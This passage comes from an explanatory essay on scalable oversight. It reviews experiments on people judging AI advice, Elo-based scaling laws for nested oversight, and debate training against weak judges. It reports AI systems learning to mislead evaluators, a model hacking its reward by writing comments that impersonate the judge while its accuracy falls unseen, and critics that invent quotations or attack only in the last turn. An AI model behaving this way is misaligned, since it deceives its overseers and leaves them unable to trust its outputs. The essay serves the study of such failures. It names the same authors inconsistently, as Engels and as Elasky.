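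These human judges mostly lacked facts. Someone who has never heard of supersonic airliners may reason well about aviation policy once told about them, so the judges' improvement is weak evidence about whether people can judge reasoning that is beyond them.

### Trusting an adviser who is usually right

In practice, an overseer usually knows what the system recommends and has some idea how reliable it is. *Confirmation bias* reproduces this situation. In its first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model that they knew was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

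After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always accepted its first answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it did make people more cautious. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would typically end about 74% confident after reading both arguments, and about 83% confident otherwise. People who read both were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but its result matches what the 2024 study of weak AI judges found.

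Participants overruled the model's wrong first answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions takes no expertise, but it would help little against a system whose false answers don't contradict each other.

The second experiment gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After about sixteen hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Both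 groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and accepts those of an assistant that is right on two-thirds of the others scores 80% without judging anything the assistant says. In that case, people did well on questions they could have answered themselves. The overall result therefore doesn't show that they could judge answers they couldn't have produced.

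### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating at the contest is $G$ and the other system's is $D$, the overseer's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D - G)/400}}.$$

A player has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Elasky and colleagues measured four contests: debate, a game of hidden roles called Mafia, finding malicious code, and a war game. They then estimated how well *nested* oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and that model oversees the next. When the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and below 15% for each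 of the others. All the rates fell further as the system became stronger.

Dividing a large gap in ability into steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the contest favours the overseer by 400 points when the two systems are equally able. A single step across a gap of 400 succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With ten steps of 40, each succeeds about 89% of the time, but all ten succeed only about 31% of the time.

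Under the Elo formula, the chance of winning declines gradually as the opponent's rating advantage grows, so a good fit is only weak evidence against the sudden drop to guesswork we would expect if judging a plan required the ability to produce one. The ratings also measure who wins a contest, which needn't depend on whether the overseer could have done the other side's work.

### Training a producer against the judge

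In the experiments so far, the debaters' weights stayed fixed, except in the study by Arnesen and colleagues. Training debaters on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, gives them many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators made more errors in judging a model's answers after the model was trained on human approval.

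Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using verdicts from a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the reward. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook Flash Lite.

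Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, but its reward kept rising, so nobody could have noticed the decline from the rewards alone. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

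When the researchers trained a critic at the same time, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a judge must be able to produce solutions itself. They prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems. A single critique then gave much less protection. When the first model could also reply to the critique, its accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the stronger judge and one critique. So a judge that probably couldn't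 produce the solutions could still give useful rewards when it was given the reply as well as the critique.

The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the opponent replied in capital letters. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained this way will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The word limit added after those trials may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

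They also trained critics with the correct answers available. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so the judge's limits mattered even when the critic knew the truth. The judge's task was harder than it is in theoretical debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flawed argument can end in a correct answer, so a judge who has confirmed a flaw may still have to solve the problem.

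Other attempts at training have had mixed results. In *Research update: RL on debate games*, a solver's accuracy rose although a weak judge increasingly rejected its correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language, and in longer debates it first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The post reports one training run per method. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in prover-estimator debate, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

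### Plans whose results come later

None of these experiments asked a judge to approve a long plan whose results arrive months later. The researchers could score every verdict immediately because the answer was already in a story, a reference book or a test program. Elasky and colleagues list long-horizon planning among the uses they hope for, but they tested code and puzzles. The researchers in these studies also didn't train a producer on a judge's approval of such plans and then wait to see whether the plans worked.

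The depot could run a small version of this test with route sheets from five years ago. Two planners who don't know what happened would debate each sheet before a clerk, and a second clerk would read the same sheets without a debate. Both clerks would also try to plan each delivery themselves, so that the depot could look separately at the ones they couldn't plan. If the planners were AI systems, the depot would have to make sure the records weren't in their training data, because otherwise they could recall what happened instead of predicting it.
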